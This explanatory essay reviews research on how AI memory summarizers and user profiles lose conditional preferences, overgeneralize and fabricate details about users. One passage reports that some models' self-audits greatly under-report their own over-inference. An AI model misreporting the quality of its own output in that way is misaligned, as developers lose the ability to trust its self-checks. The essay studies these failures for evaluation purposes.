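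Marek's case reveals a problem in the answer key. He gives his coin only to friends of at least seven years, and the question is whether he will give it to a friend of eight years. The benchmark's expected answer is yes, which treats "only if" as "if and only if". The reader model replied that he probably would, but that it wasn't guaranteed. That reply is better, because the condition doesn't require him to give the coin to every friend of at least seven years. These cases are illustrations, so they can't show how often either problem occurs.

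### How four memory systems treat the rules

Garg and colleagues tested four systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and StructMem. Mem0 extracts separate facts. The version they describe can also update or delete old entries, a design the company has since abandoned. A-MEM writes descriptive notes and links them. StructMem extracts people, things and the relations between them, and stores these as a graph.

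The paper describes the fourth system, SimpleMem, inconsistently. A table lists it as keeping every turn verbatim, while the text describes it as compressing and filtering. The text is more likely to be right, because the paper also varies the language model inside SimpleMem and includes it among the systems that compress too much, and neither would make sense for a system that keeps the original words. SimpleMem's results are therefore poor evidence about verbatim storage.

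All four systems over-compressed the hard conditional essays, either changing the original message or dropping precise details. StructMem did comparatively well on conditional facts, perhaps because a graph can record a link between a behavior and its trigger. Retrieving more entries for each question helped little when the summary had lost the detail, because retrieval can't restore something, such as the number 8, that no entry contains.

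The systems lost these details from essays of fewer than 200 tokens, which would have fitted into any prompt, so a condition can be lost without a long transcript. On the hard essays, systems that used more tokens per memory were generally more accurate, as expected if pressure to be brief causes the losses. But this is weak evidence, because the systems differ in much more than the length of their memories.

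For comparison, Garg and colleagues built Verbatim-RAG, a system without a summarizer. It stores each conversation whole and uses embeddings to select the ones nearest to the question. Any condition in an essay therefore stays in memory, which rules out storage and summary errors. Of all the tasks, it did best on Conditional-Facts, which supports the view that summarizing causes most of the errors there. But it almost never beat all four of the other systems, so at least some of them can summarize without losing much accuracy overall. It also used about as many tokens as A-MEM, more than most systems in the test.

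### Peculiar details and compatible preferences

A second task, Persona-Retrieval, is relevant to rare details such as Ruth's wish about spiders. Each of its 100 essays has 10 to 15 sentences and contains at least four or five peculiarities of one person. Yuki Tanaka, for example, refuses shellfish because it gives her severe hives, and a later question asks which food to avoid serving her. Just under half of the 300 questions are like this. The others are about a different person, to check that the system doesn't apply Yuki's allergy to someone else.

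Most of the systems lost details by compressing these longer essays too much. Mem0 often failed to record details because its language model issued too few save commands. Ruth's wish about spiders could disappear in the same way if she mentioned it in the middle of a long message about her garden. However, the essays share a pool of only 30 names, so the memory contains different people with the same name, which makes some questions harder for reasons unrelated to compression.

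A summary can also keep a detail but drop what makes it important. Garg and colleagues give the example of a summarizer that turns "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" into "allergic to peanuts". An assistant ordering food could still avoid peanuts, but it would have less reason to ask the restaurant about trace amounts.

Coexisting-Facts tests whether a system can hold several compatible preferences at once. For each of 100 categories, a user mentions two to five things they like, each in a separate conversation. For example, one user wears a fedora for a classic touch, beanies on chilly days and a bucket hat on sunny weekends. The question is what to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a complete answer includes all three hats.

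The designers suspected that a system might mistake a new preference for a contradiction and overwrite the old one. Mem0 has the most scope for this error, but it stored these short statements accurately and did well on the task. This is only partly reassuring for Ruth, because the task uses plainly compatible preferences, such as a fedora and a beanie. It doesn't test pairs like "likes short answers" and "wants every step explained", which look contradictory unless the entries include the situation.

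Each hat preference also has a condition, but the scoring ignores it. The judge checks that the memory still identifies each preference, so "sushi" must not become "Asian food". A system could reduce the three statements to "likes fedoras, beanies and bucket hats" and get full marks, even though it could no longer recommend the right hat for snow. High scores on Coexisting-Facts therefore don't show that conditions survive.

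Most errors on this task came from retrieval. StructMem did well with conditional facts but very badly here. A question about five preferences needs five particular entries. If the system retrieves only five, a single irrelevant entry makes the answer incomplete, so retrieving more entries helped.

In the remaining task, Long-Hop, the answer depends on a chain of statements from separate conversations. For example, Carlos loves rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question is what he ends up doing on the afternoons he loves. In one published failure, the system retrieved the first statement but not the other two, because a question about afternoons has little in common with a statement about banana bread. A system can likewise retrieve a rule without its exception when the two are stored as separate entries.

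Verbatim-RAG was weakest on Coexisting-Facts and Long-Hop. It keeps every original word but does not link related statements or put them in similar terms, so the search often misses some of them. The reader model cannot use a condition that the search misses, just as it cannot use one that a summarizer dropped, but a better search could still find the missed condition.

### Stronger models and other limits

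Putting a stronger language model inside the memory systems didn't improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes reduced it. Garg and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture limits it more than its model's intelligence does. Even with a more capable model, Mem0 still has to break an essay into separate facts, and StructMem still has to turn it into a graph. They add that reasoning models can write overly long memories, which fill the prompt with irrelevant text.

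The comparison covered GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. The first three are their makers' smaller models, so the result may not extend to the most capable ones. The experiment varied the model inside each memory system but kept the same reader model, so it doesn't show whether a stronger reader would make better use of a vague condition.

Garg and colleagues intend the benchmark for diagnosing errors and caution against using it to predict how systems perform in practice. Language models wrote all the items, and most of the rules concern the habits of other people or pets. Memory systems may be better at recording what users want for themselves, since these systems are usually built to do that.

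The rules also differ in form from Ruth's preference. "Only after a negotiation" restricts a behavior to one situation, while Ruth has a usual preference that reverses in one situation. The benchmark can't show whether a summarizer handles "except when" better or worse than "only when". It also can't reliably distinguish systems with similar scores, because each variant has only 100 questions. A system that answers half of them correctly has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 60%.

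### Preferences that users reveal through feedback

People often reveal the conditions on their preferences by complaining about a reply instead of stating them outright. Kim and colleagues simulate this with users whose preferences depend on a "context factor", which is a person, tool, place or other feature of the task. In their main example, a researcher asks an assistant to help revise papers. The researcher wants the paper to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and on computational methods when it is Dr. Park.

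Kim and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 252 users, each with eight context factors and a preference for each factor. GPT-4o then simulated the user and Llama 3.1 8B the assistant. The opening request in each session named the context factor but did not reveal the preference. GPT-4o scored each reply against the preference and hinted at what was still missing, until a reply scored 10 out of 10. The researchers chose a weak model for the assistant because more mistakes lead to more feedback, which reveals more of the preference.

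Each user supplies three histories, which makes 756 in total. A history has eight past sessions followed by a new request:

- In a consistent history, two past sessions have the same context factor and preference as the new request, and the other six concern different factors.
- A contrastive history also includes two sessions with a similar factor but an opposite preference, such as Dr. Park when the new request concerns Dr. Chen.
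- In a changing history, the user held the opposite preference about the same factor in two earlier sessions and has since changed it.

The past sessions total about 8,200 tokens on average. Human annotators checked that the user's messages expressed every part of the relevant preferences, and Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the histories by hand.

In the inference task, a model reads the history and the new request, then describes the user's likely preference in at most 30 words. GPT-4o breaks this description and the true preference into short checklists and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's items that the true preference covers, and recall is the share of the true preference's items that the model's description covers. Partial matches get half credit. Suppose Ruth wants every step explained and the faulty line quoted. A model that infers "explain every step and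 keep it brief" gets one of its two items right and finds one of her two wishes, so its precision and recall are both 50%.

Precision is the most relevant score for flat rules, because it falls when a model carries a preference over from another situation, as happens here with "keep it brief". The scores are only approximate, because although GPT-4o agreed substantially with the majority of human annotators on such comparisons, the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

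### Errors without any summary

None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall over all histories, even with every word of the past sessions in the prompt. The table gives a simple average over the ten models and the results of the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Past sessions | Average precision | Average recall | Claude 3.7 Sonnet precision | Claude 3.7 Sonnet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
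| Consistent | 36% | 51% | 53% | 66% |
| Contrastive | 34% | 48% | 48% | 62% |
| Changing | 41% | 57% | 47% | 66% |
| Relevant sessions only | 59% | 77% | 70% | 85% |

For the last row, Kim and colleagues removed every session that didn't share the preference behind the new request. They call this the oracle setting, because a real system would not know in advance which sessions to remove. Removing them raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 20 to 30 points for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 55.8 to 76.3, which closes nearly half of its gap to a perfect score, so choosing the right sessions accounts for much of the difficulty. The rest comes mostly from having to infer the user's preference from indirect feedback, along with some noise in the scoring.

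An opposite preference in the history lowered average precision and recall by only two or three points compared with consistent histories. Scores were already low without the conflict, so the small drop doesn't necessarily show that models can distinguish between Dr. Chen and Dr. Park. Consistent histories also contain six sessions about other factors, which include many unsuitable preferences that a model could apply.

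Surprisingly, inference was no harder on histories in which the user changed their mind. Kim and colleagues found that models did better when the relevant sessions came near the end of the history. This is usually the case after a change of mind, since the new preference has to come after the old one. A model that favors recent sessions will therefore do well on these histories without recognizing that anything changed. With a conditional preference, the same bias would make the reply depend on whether Ruth had last asked about trains or about a crash.

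Kim and colleagues inspected 50 poor responses from each of two models. The model had used preferences from the wrong context in 86% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses and 40% of the Llama 3.1 405B responses. Half of Llama's errors came from relying on the request itself or on common sense instead of the history. Vague or invented preferences made up no more than 10% of errors for either model. The inspected responses all came from roughly the worst quarter, so these percentages don't describe errors in general.

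The models made all of these errors without a summarizer. The prompt contained the user's words and the name of the co-author or tool, and the models still applied preferences outside their scope. Even a perfect record of Ruth's conversations would therefore not guarantee that she gets long answers only when she is debugging. An experiment can attribute a wrong answer to the summarizer only if it also tests the same reader model on the full transcript.

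### Full dialogues compared with session summaries

Kim and colleagues made this comparison by having each model summarize the past sessions and then repeat both tasks with its own summaries in place of the dialogues. In the second task, the model writes a reply to the new request, and GPT-4o scores the reply from 1 to 10 for how well it satisfies the user's true preference.

| Model | Inference F1, dialogues | Inference F1, summaries | Reply score, dialogues | Reply score, summaries |
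|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 41.8 | 4.76 | 5.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 43.0 | 4.93 | 5.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.9 | 44.5 | 6.14 | 6.41 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 41.2 | 6.76 | 6.92 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 45.9 | 6.46 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.4 | 44.1 | 6.54 | 6.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 50.1 | 5.78 | 6.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 46.4 | 6.47 | 7.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 7.68 | 7.70 |
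| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 53.3 | 7.16 | 7.57 |

Summaries helped the three weakest models most. Mistral 7B scored 13 points higher on inference when it used notes it had written itself, so the benefit can't have come from a stronger model's understanding of the sessions. Summarizing probably helped by splitting the task into two easier steps. The model first has to decide only what the user wanted in each session, and then it can search short notes instead of 8,200 tokens of dialogue.

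The three models with the best scores on full dialogues all did slightly worse on inference with summaries. Kim and colleagues associate this decline with reasoning models, but Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had the largest drop, isn't sold as a reasoning model, and o3-mini, which is one, improved. Any model that can get more out of the full dialogue may lose more when it has only a summary.

The losses mostly didn't make the replies worse. With summaries, nine of the ten models wrote replies that satisfied the preference better, including three of the four whose inference had declined. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which did slightly worse on both tasks. So a summary can lose some detail and still improve the reply, presumably because it makes the preferences easier to notice.

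Across the ten models, summaries raised average recall from 52% to 57% but average precision only from 37% to 38%. They helped the models identify users' preferences but hardly helped them decide which ones applied to the new request. On contrastive histories, average F1 rose from about 40 to 44, so for most models the summaries evidently didn't erase the differences between situations. Among the models that did worse with summaries, Gemini 2.0 Pro lost most on contrastive histories, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost most on consistent ones. Lost conditions may explain Gemini's decline, but they are a less obvious explanation for Claude's.

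The summary prompt gave conditions a good chance of surviving. It required a detailed account of every session, with the user's context under one heading and the preferences under another, and set no word limit. For Ruth, the result might be one note with the context "asking about train times" and the preference "short answers", and another with "debugging code" and "every step explained". The systems that Garg and colleagues tested were not instructed to record the situation separately. That may be one reason they lost more, though the benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison.

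Kim and colleagues also made the situation easy to recognize, because the new request always names the context factor. A model can match "Dr. Chen" in the request with "Dr. Chen" in a note. Ruth's error message wouldn't include the word "debugging", so it would be harder to match to her notes.

The newest of the ten models in this experiment are from February 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The effect of summaries may also have changed. If stronger models do gain less from summaries on inference, the latest ones might do better with the full dialogue than with a summary, but extrapolating from ten older models is risky.

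Above all, no model had to merge the summaries of eight sessions into one profile, so none had to decide what to do when two sessions disagreed. Ruth's two notes are both correct on their own. A summarizer that has to combine them in a single line can write "short answers, except when debugging", keep whichever preference came up more often, or settle on "medium-length answers", which wouldn't suit her in either situation.

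## Measurements on real people's ratings and interviews

Researchers can't check a real person's profile against a list of planted conditions, but they can use held-out labels to measure how much it lost in total. That total covers everything the profile left out or garbled, so lost conditions are only one possible part of it.

### What a profile keeps of a person's ratings

Sorensen and colleagues measured the share of usable information from someone's past ratings that is preserved in a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. They divided how much the profile reduces the reader model's loss by how much the raw ratings reduce it. The loss on each question is −log(p), where p is the probability the reader model gave to the rater's actual answer.

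The researchers trained the reader model but left the summarizer as it was, partly so that it would keep writing profiles people can understand. The reader model learned from half of the raters, and the test used the other half, so it could not succeed by memorizing individuals. Four of the datasets were large enough for firm comparisons:

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
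| OpinionQA | Questions from a US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral, immoral or dependent on context | 4,500 | 199,000 |

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets. Only three of these cover real people, because each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty that the researchers treated as a person. Results on two smaller datasets were much noisier. One of these contains people's choices between chatbot replies, which is closer to an assistant's work than any of the large four.

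The share also depends on the summarizer. On DICES, profiles from two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, did not predict ratings significantly better than no information.

To check that the reader model was responding to the profiles' content, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini a question, two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and asked it to match each profile to its answers. Gemini was right in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They made the task easier by choosing pairs of profiles with very different predictions. Still, the reader model evidently used the plain meaning of the text, so it is less likely that the profiles contained the missing information and the reader model ignored it.

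### Two different losses with the same score

Knowing that a profile preserves about 70% of the information in a user's history isn't enough to tell which information it lost. Suppose half of all users are like Ruth, who wants short answers except in the 5% of her requests that concern debugging, and the other half want the opposite in every case. A reader model given no information about the user can do no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit per request. If the raw history contains the whole pattern, a model given that history has zero loss.

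If the reader model has learned how often flat profiles like "likes short answers" are right, it assigns short answers a probability of 95% when given this one, and its average loss is 0.286 bits. Another profile might include the debugging condition but word it so vaguely that the model assigns the right answer a probability of only 82% each time. The loss is then −log2(0.82), also about 0.286 bits, so both profiles preserve 71% of the information. Yet Ruth gets the wrong length in every debugging session with the flat profile, while the vague one always gets her the right length, as long as the reader model picks the likelier answer.

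Rare exceptions can weigh more in this measure than in accuracy, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The flat profile is right 95% of the time but still loses 29% of the information.

Sorensen and colleagues report the share for each dataset as a whole, without separating ratings that fit a person's usual pattern from ratings that depart from it. The missing part could be due to omitted exceptions, vague wording or values the person doesn't hold. They warn about the last of these, because several different values can explain the same ratings and the summarizer may pick one arbitrarily. They also leave open how a reader model handles conflicting values within one profile, as Ruth's assistant would have to if her profile contained both "likes short answers" and "wants every step explained".

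### Eight profiles for everyone

Another experiment by Sorensen and colleagues bears on how individual these profiles are. They randomly selected 100 candidate profiles and searched for a small set that would serve all raters. They assigned each rater the profile in the set that best predicted that person's known ratings.

On DICES and OpinionQA, eight shared profiles predicted new ratings about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. On Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism, shared profiles preserved at least 20% but did clearly worse than individual ones.

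The raters in DICES and OpinionQA may fall into a few types with few idiosyncrasies to lose, or the summarizer may have failed to record their idiosyncrasies. Either would explain why individual profiles predicted no better than shared ones. The first explanation is plausible for OpinionQA, where one shared profile went almost entirely to self-described conservatives and another mostly to liberals. But raw ratings generally predicted better than profiles, so the summarizer probably left something out. The shared profiles also had an advantage, because the researchers matched them to raters by how well they predicted and did not check individual profiles this way before using them.

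With two shared profiles, DICES raters divide into those with a high tolerance for offensive language and those who react strongly to it. With four, the profiles include phrases such as "Context and intent matter", from which the reader model can infer that a rater's judgment is conditional but not what it depends on. On the chatbot dataset, some profiles include "Appreciates simplicity" and others "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". Ruth fits both descriptions, depending on what she is doing, but the method assigns each person to only one profile.

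### Summaries of two-hour interviews

An assistant's transcripts contain far more of a person's own words than ratings do. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews, which are also much richer than ratings. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, along with other tests, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model with each person's transcript in its prompt predicted that person's answers.

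To find out how much depended on the participants' exact words, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce each interview to short labeled facts, and repeated the predictions with these in place of the transcript. The original analysis used GPT-4o for the predictions too. A later revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for them and gives these results for 150 survey questions:

| What the model knew about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
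|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| (The participants' own consistency after two weeks) | 79.5% |

The summary kept 91% of the full interview's accuracy gain over demographic details. It was 0.8 points less accurate than the full interview, a small but statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 0.9). The 91% isn't comparable with the 70% for value profiles, because it is based on accuracy rather than loss, and its baseline is demographic details rather than no information about the person.

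The random-fifth result is a reason not to read too much into the 91%. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, and the model still kept 74% of the lead. If losing that much reduces the lead so little, losing a single "except when" will hardly change it. One reason is that the interviews weren't about the survey. They state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four more. For the other half, the interviews contain little relevant information that a summary could omit.

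The format may also have helped, because a labeled fact can include a qualification if the summarizer writes one. For example, one published entry reads "Two children, but they are not living with the interviewee".

The summaries seem to have preserved general attitudes better than precise details. In the GPT-4o version, which covered 100 of the participants, accuracy on ordinary survey questions was 64.0% with the interview and 63.4% with the summary. On questions with numeric answers, using the summary raised the average error from 0.09 to 0.12 and lowered the correlation with people's real answers from 0.86 to 0.80. The sample is small and the analysis was exploratory, but the pattern resembles the case of Thorne's automatons, where the memory recorded the subject without the threshold.

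A short paragraph that each participant wrote about their background and personality did much worse than either. On the survey questions, it was no more useful than demographic details. With only that paragraph, the model's answers agreed more with a demographic stereotype than with the person. A model with little information about someone apparently fills the gaps with what is typical of their group, so a short profile can lead it to infer too much even if every sentence in the profile is true.

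None of these averages separates conditional attitudes from unconditional ones, although the survey includes questions that could, such as whether abortion should be legal after a rape or when the family is poor. Someone who answers yes to one and no to the other has a conditional attitude, and the summary "opposes abortion" would lead to a wrong prediction for one of them. Given the full interviews, GPT-4o predicted answers to the seven abortion questions with 79% to 92% accuracy. Repeating this test with the summaries, only for people whose answers differ between circumstances, would measure the loss of conditions almost directly.

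### Conditions that the conversation never contained

The interviews didn't help predict how participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. No version of the prompt predicted their choices more closely than the sample's average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act under different incentives. Some people, for instance, become much more generous when their reputation is at stake. If that is right, the transcripts didn't contain these conditions, so even a perfect summarizer could not have preserved them.

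A system can reduce this problem by asking users about their preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks a person open-ended questions about how they want a task done, then uses the conversation to make decisions on their behalf. It was an early example of testing such predictors on held-out labels. The method uses questions because people have fuzzy preferences and imperfect insight into them, so they leave things out when they write instructions unaided. An assistant that asked Ruth whether she ever wants longer answers might learn, before her first crash, that she wants them when debugging.

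The paper compares interactive questioning with two other ways of getting information from people, having them write their own prompts and having them label examples. It doesn't measure what happens when a summarizer later condenses the conversation into a profile.

### When a profile beats the raw history

In Park and colleagues' interviews and Sorensen and colleagues' ratings, the original material predicted better than the profile. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* reports that the profile predicted better. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change their minds. The task is to predict whether a given comment changed the poster's mind, using the poster's earlier posts and comments, which average 784 per poster.

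The system first writes a search query aimed at what would matter for persuading this person, such as whether they put individual autonomy above collective benefit in health care. It retrieves a few records, and a summarizer turns them into a profile. To train the summarizer, the researchers generated several candidate profiles for each post and rewarded those that led to correct predictions. The table gives F1 scores in percent for three reader models:

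| What the reader model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 34.6 | 32.8 | 25.3 |
| Retrieved records, unsummarized | 29.5 | 41.8 | 13.2 |
| Summary of the whole history (HSumm) | 32.4 | 40.6 | 11.3 |
| Profile from the untrained summarizer | 38.9 | 39.3 | 17.0 |
| Profile from the trained summarizer | 40.0 | 46.6 | 27.9 |

The trained profiles beat raw records with every reader model. The untrained ones helped the two smaller models but did worse than raw records with Llama 70B. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users: summaries helped the weakest models most. For GPT-4o mini, the advantage of the trained profiles depends on the measure. The model ranked successful comments above unsuccessful ones about equally well with profiles and raw records, and slightly better with neither.

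These profiles also differ from the kind an assistant stores, because the summarizer reads the post first and writes a new profile for each question. Such a system could read Ruth's crash report, look up her earlier debugging sessions and write "wants every step explained", and leaving out the condition would do no harm. The next day it could write "likes short answers" for a question about trains, without having to combine the two preferences in one profile.

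In the study's analysis, descriptions of how a person reasons were associated with better predictions on posts that evaluate political matters and worse predictions on posts that evaluate social or moral matters. No kind of content helped everywhere, so a single standing profile would have had to include content useful for some questions and misleading for others. But the analysis breaks down results by topic and type of claim, and doesn't show whether the profiles kept conditions that users had stated.

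Summaries of people's whole histories, which are more like standing profiles, also did poorly on OpinionQA, where two methods of this kind scored 42.2% and 40.1%, below the 43.5% that the same reader model achieved without any information. By contrast, Sorensen and colleagues' profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information on questions from the same source. The setups differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate reader model for each kind of input, while the persuasion study used its reader models unchanged. The most useful records also differed between the persuasion study's reader models. For a given post, the five most useful records for any two models had on average only one or two in common. A poor score for a profile may therefore reflect the reader model as much as the summarizer.

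### How people rated replies based on a profile

Predicting a person's preferences accurately doesn't guarantee a good reply. Of these studies, only the experiment by Kirk and colleagues had the people described in the profiles talk to the resulting models. The participants, from 52 countries, returned in 2025, two years after they had first rated chatbot replies. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which: a generic model, one with information about the participant in its prompt, one trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and one trained to adapt to the participant's own earlier ratings.

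Participants preferred the generic model to the one with personal information in its prompt. After the opening replies, they chose the generic model in 22.0% of trials and the prompted model in 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the prompted model 3.6 points lower than the generic one on a 100-point scale.

This result combines participants whose model was prompted with only their demographic details and others whose prompt also included GPT-4o's prose portrait of them. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal and mostly pool them, but a footnote gives an average rating of 52 with demographic details alone and 59 with the portrait. The generic model's average also works out to about 59, since the individually trained model averaged 65, which was 5.8 points higher. So models given the portrait seem to have been rated about the same as a model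 that knew nothing about the person.

Length accounts for part of the prompted models' disadvantage. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, the generic model's averaged 306, and people tended to choose longer replies. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. Outdated profiles are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

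The experiment can't show whether the portraits lost anything important, because no model received the raw conversations for comparison. The portraits could have omitted what mattered, or the reader model (Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters) could have used them poorly.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o could predict a participant's ranking of the four conversations from the participant's demographic details and statements about their values and how AI should behave. It identified the participant's favorite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 68.8% of the time. Some of the improvement over guessing can be achieved without knowing anything about the individual, because certain models were more popular with everyone.

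The conversations covered four situations: a free choice of topic, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. Comparing them is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether preferences depend on context. The retired man whose portrait says he likes neutral, factual replies on contentious topics might want a warmer reply when he talks about a bereavement. The models' relative popularity didn't differ significantly between situations. But that comparison averages over all participants, so if some wanted more warmth in the wellbeing conversation and others wanted less, the differences could cancel out.

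## Experiments on overgeneralization: single remarks and repeated rewriting

To see whether a model has turned a single remark into a lasting trait, researchers have to compare each claim it makes about a person with what the person said, because average scores on surveys and ratings can't show this. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) made this comparison for 143,616 claims in *The Personalization Mirage*.

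### What models add to three facts

The benchmark MirageBench consists of 150 invented people. Each has a hidden profile of 15 attributes and has told an assistant exactly three facts. Alex Chen, for example, is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models received each person's three facts and carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. The average reply made roughly 13 claims about the user.

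Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge. It extracted the claims and gave each one of four labels. The shares are averages over the twelve models:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Someone who went climbing last weekend enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Someone who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
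| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | A software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat is looking for an adventurous partner | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference. The over-inference rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge in 95% of cases on whether a claim was over-inference. Most of the disagreements were over claims that the judge had labeled reasonable, of which the annotator labeled 14 out of 100 unsupported. If the same pattern held for all the claims, the average rate would be about 46%.

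About three-quarters of the over-inference was fabrication, and the amount depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
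| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, but its results show 57.8%. The facts about Alex cover a job, a climbing trip and a cat, so a model that tries to describe Alex's apartment has to make something up. The judge also counted claims implied by the request as fabrications. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary, "is planning a weekend trip" was a fabrication unless one of the three facts mentioned travel. These results mainly show models inventing details they weren't given but needed for the task.

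Ruth's pizza order is a different problem because the profile overgeneralized from something she did say. The stereotype label covers one kind of overgeneralization, in which a fact about someone's job becomes a claim about their taste. Such claims were more common for people who fit expectations (12.7%) than for people who defied them (7.6%), such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting.

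But there is no label for a standing trait inferred from one occasion. The paper's example of a grounded claim, that the user enjoys rock climbing, comes from a single outing, although the user did call it amazing. The supposed night owl wrote "oops" about being awake at 4 a.m., which suggests that the late night was unusual. Both claims may be true, but the judge can accept such inferences, so the 41.6% leaves out an unknown number of errors like Ruth's.

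The rate may also be too high for user profiles because listing what is known about a user is a different task from writing something for them, such as a dating profile. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, and to mark each item as stated or inferred, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. An incorrect claim isn't quite the same as an unsupported one, but the difference between the rates is large enough to suggest that models invent much less when they list facts about a user than when they write something for that user.

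A developer might try to catch the remaining errors by having the summarizer check its own work. In the experiment, each model audited its own replies. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge flagged 49%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58%, more than the judge's 43%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it (rank correlation −0.60), though this is uncertain with so few models (95% confidence interval −0.90 to 0.06). Within a single model, the audits did help identify the worse replies, and they did so fairly well for nine of the twelve. A self-audit can therefore help a developer choose which entries to review, but a low number of reported problems doesn't necessarily mean the summarizer made few errors.

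### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

Summarizing a research paper is more like writing a user profile than planning a weekend is, because the model is given the source and only has to shorten it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

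They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a finding about particular people into a general statement, change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. The same changes would take Ruth's profile from "ordered a vegetarian pizza on Friday" to "eats vegetarian food" and then to "should get vegetarian recipes".

In one of the originals, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at either of two weekly doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary kept the patient group but dropped the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

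The table shows how often the newer models wrongly broadened or narrowed a conclusion when summarizing 100 medical abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee asked only some of the models to be accurate.

| Model | Broadened, plain request | Narrowed, plain request | Broadened, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 2% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 3% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 3% | 67% |
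| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | 5% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 2% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 3% | 8% |

Every model in the table broadened conclusions several times as often as it narrowed them. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because it would produce both errors about equally often. The Claude models broadened conclusions least often, and their summaries as a group didn't differ significantly from the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet still broadened about one conclusion in five.

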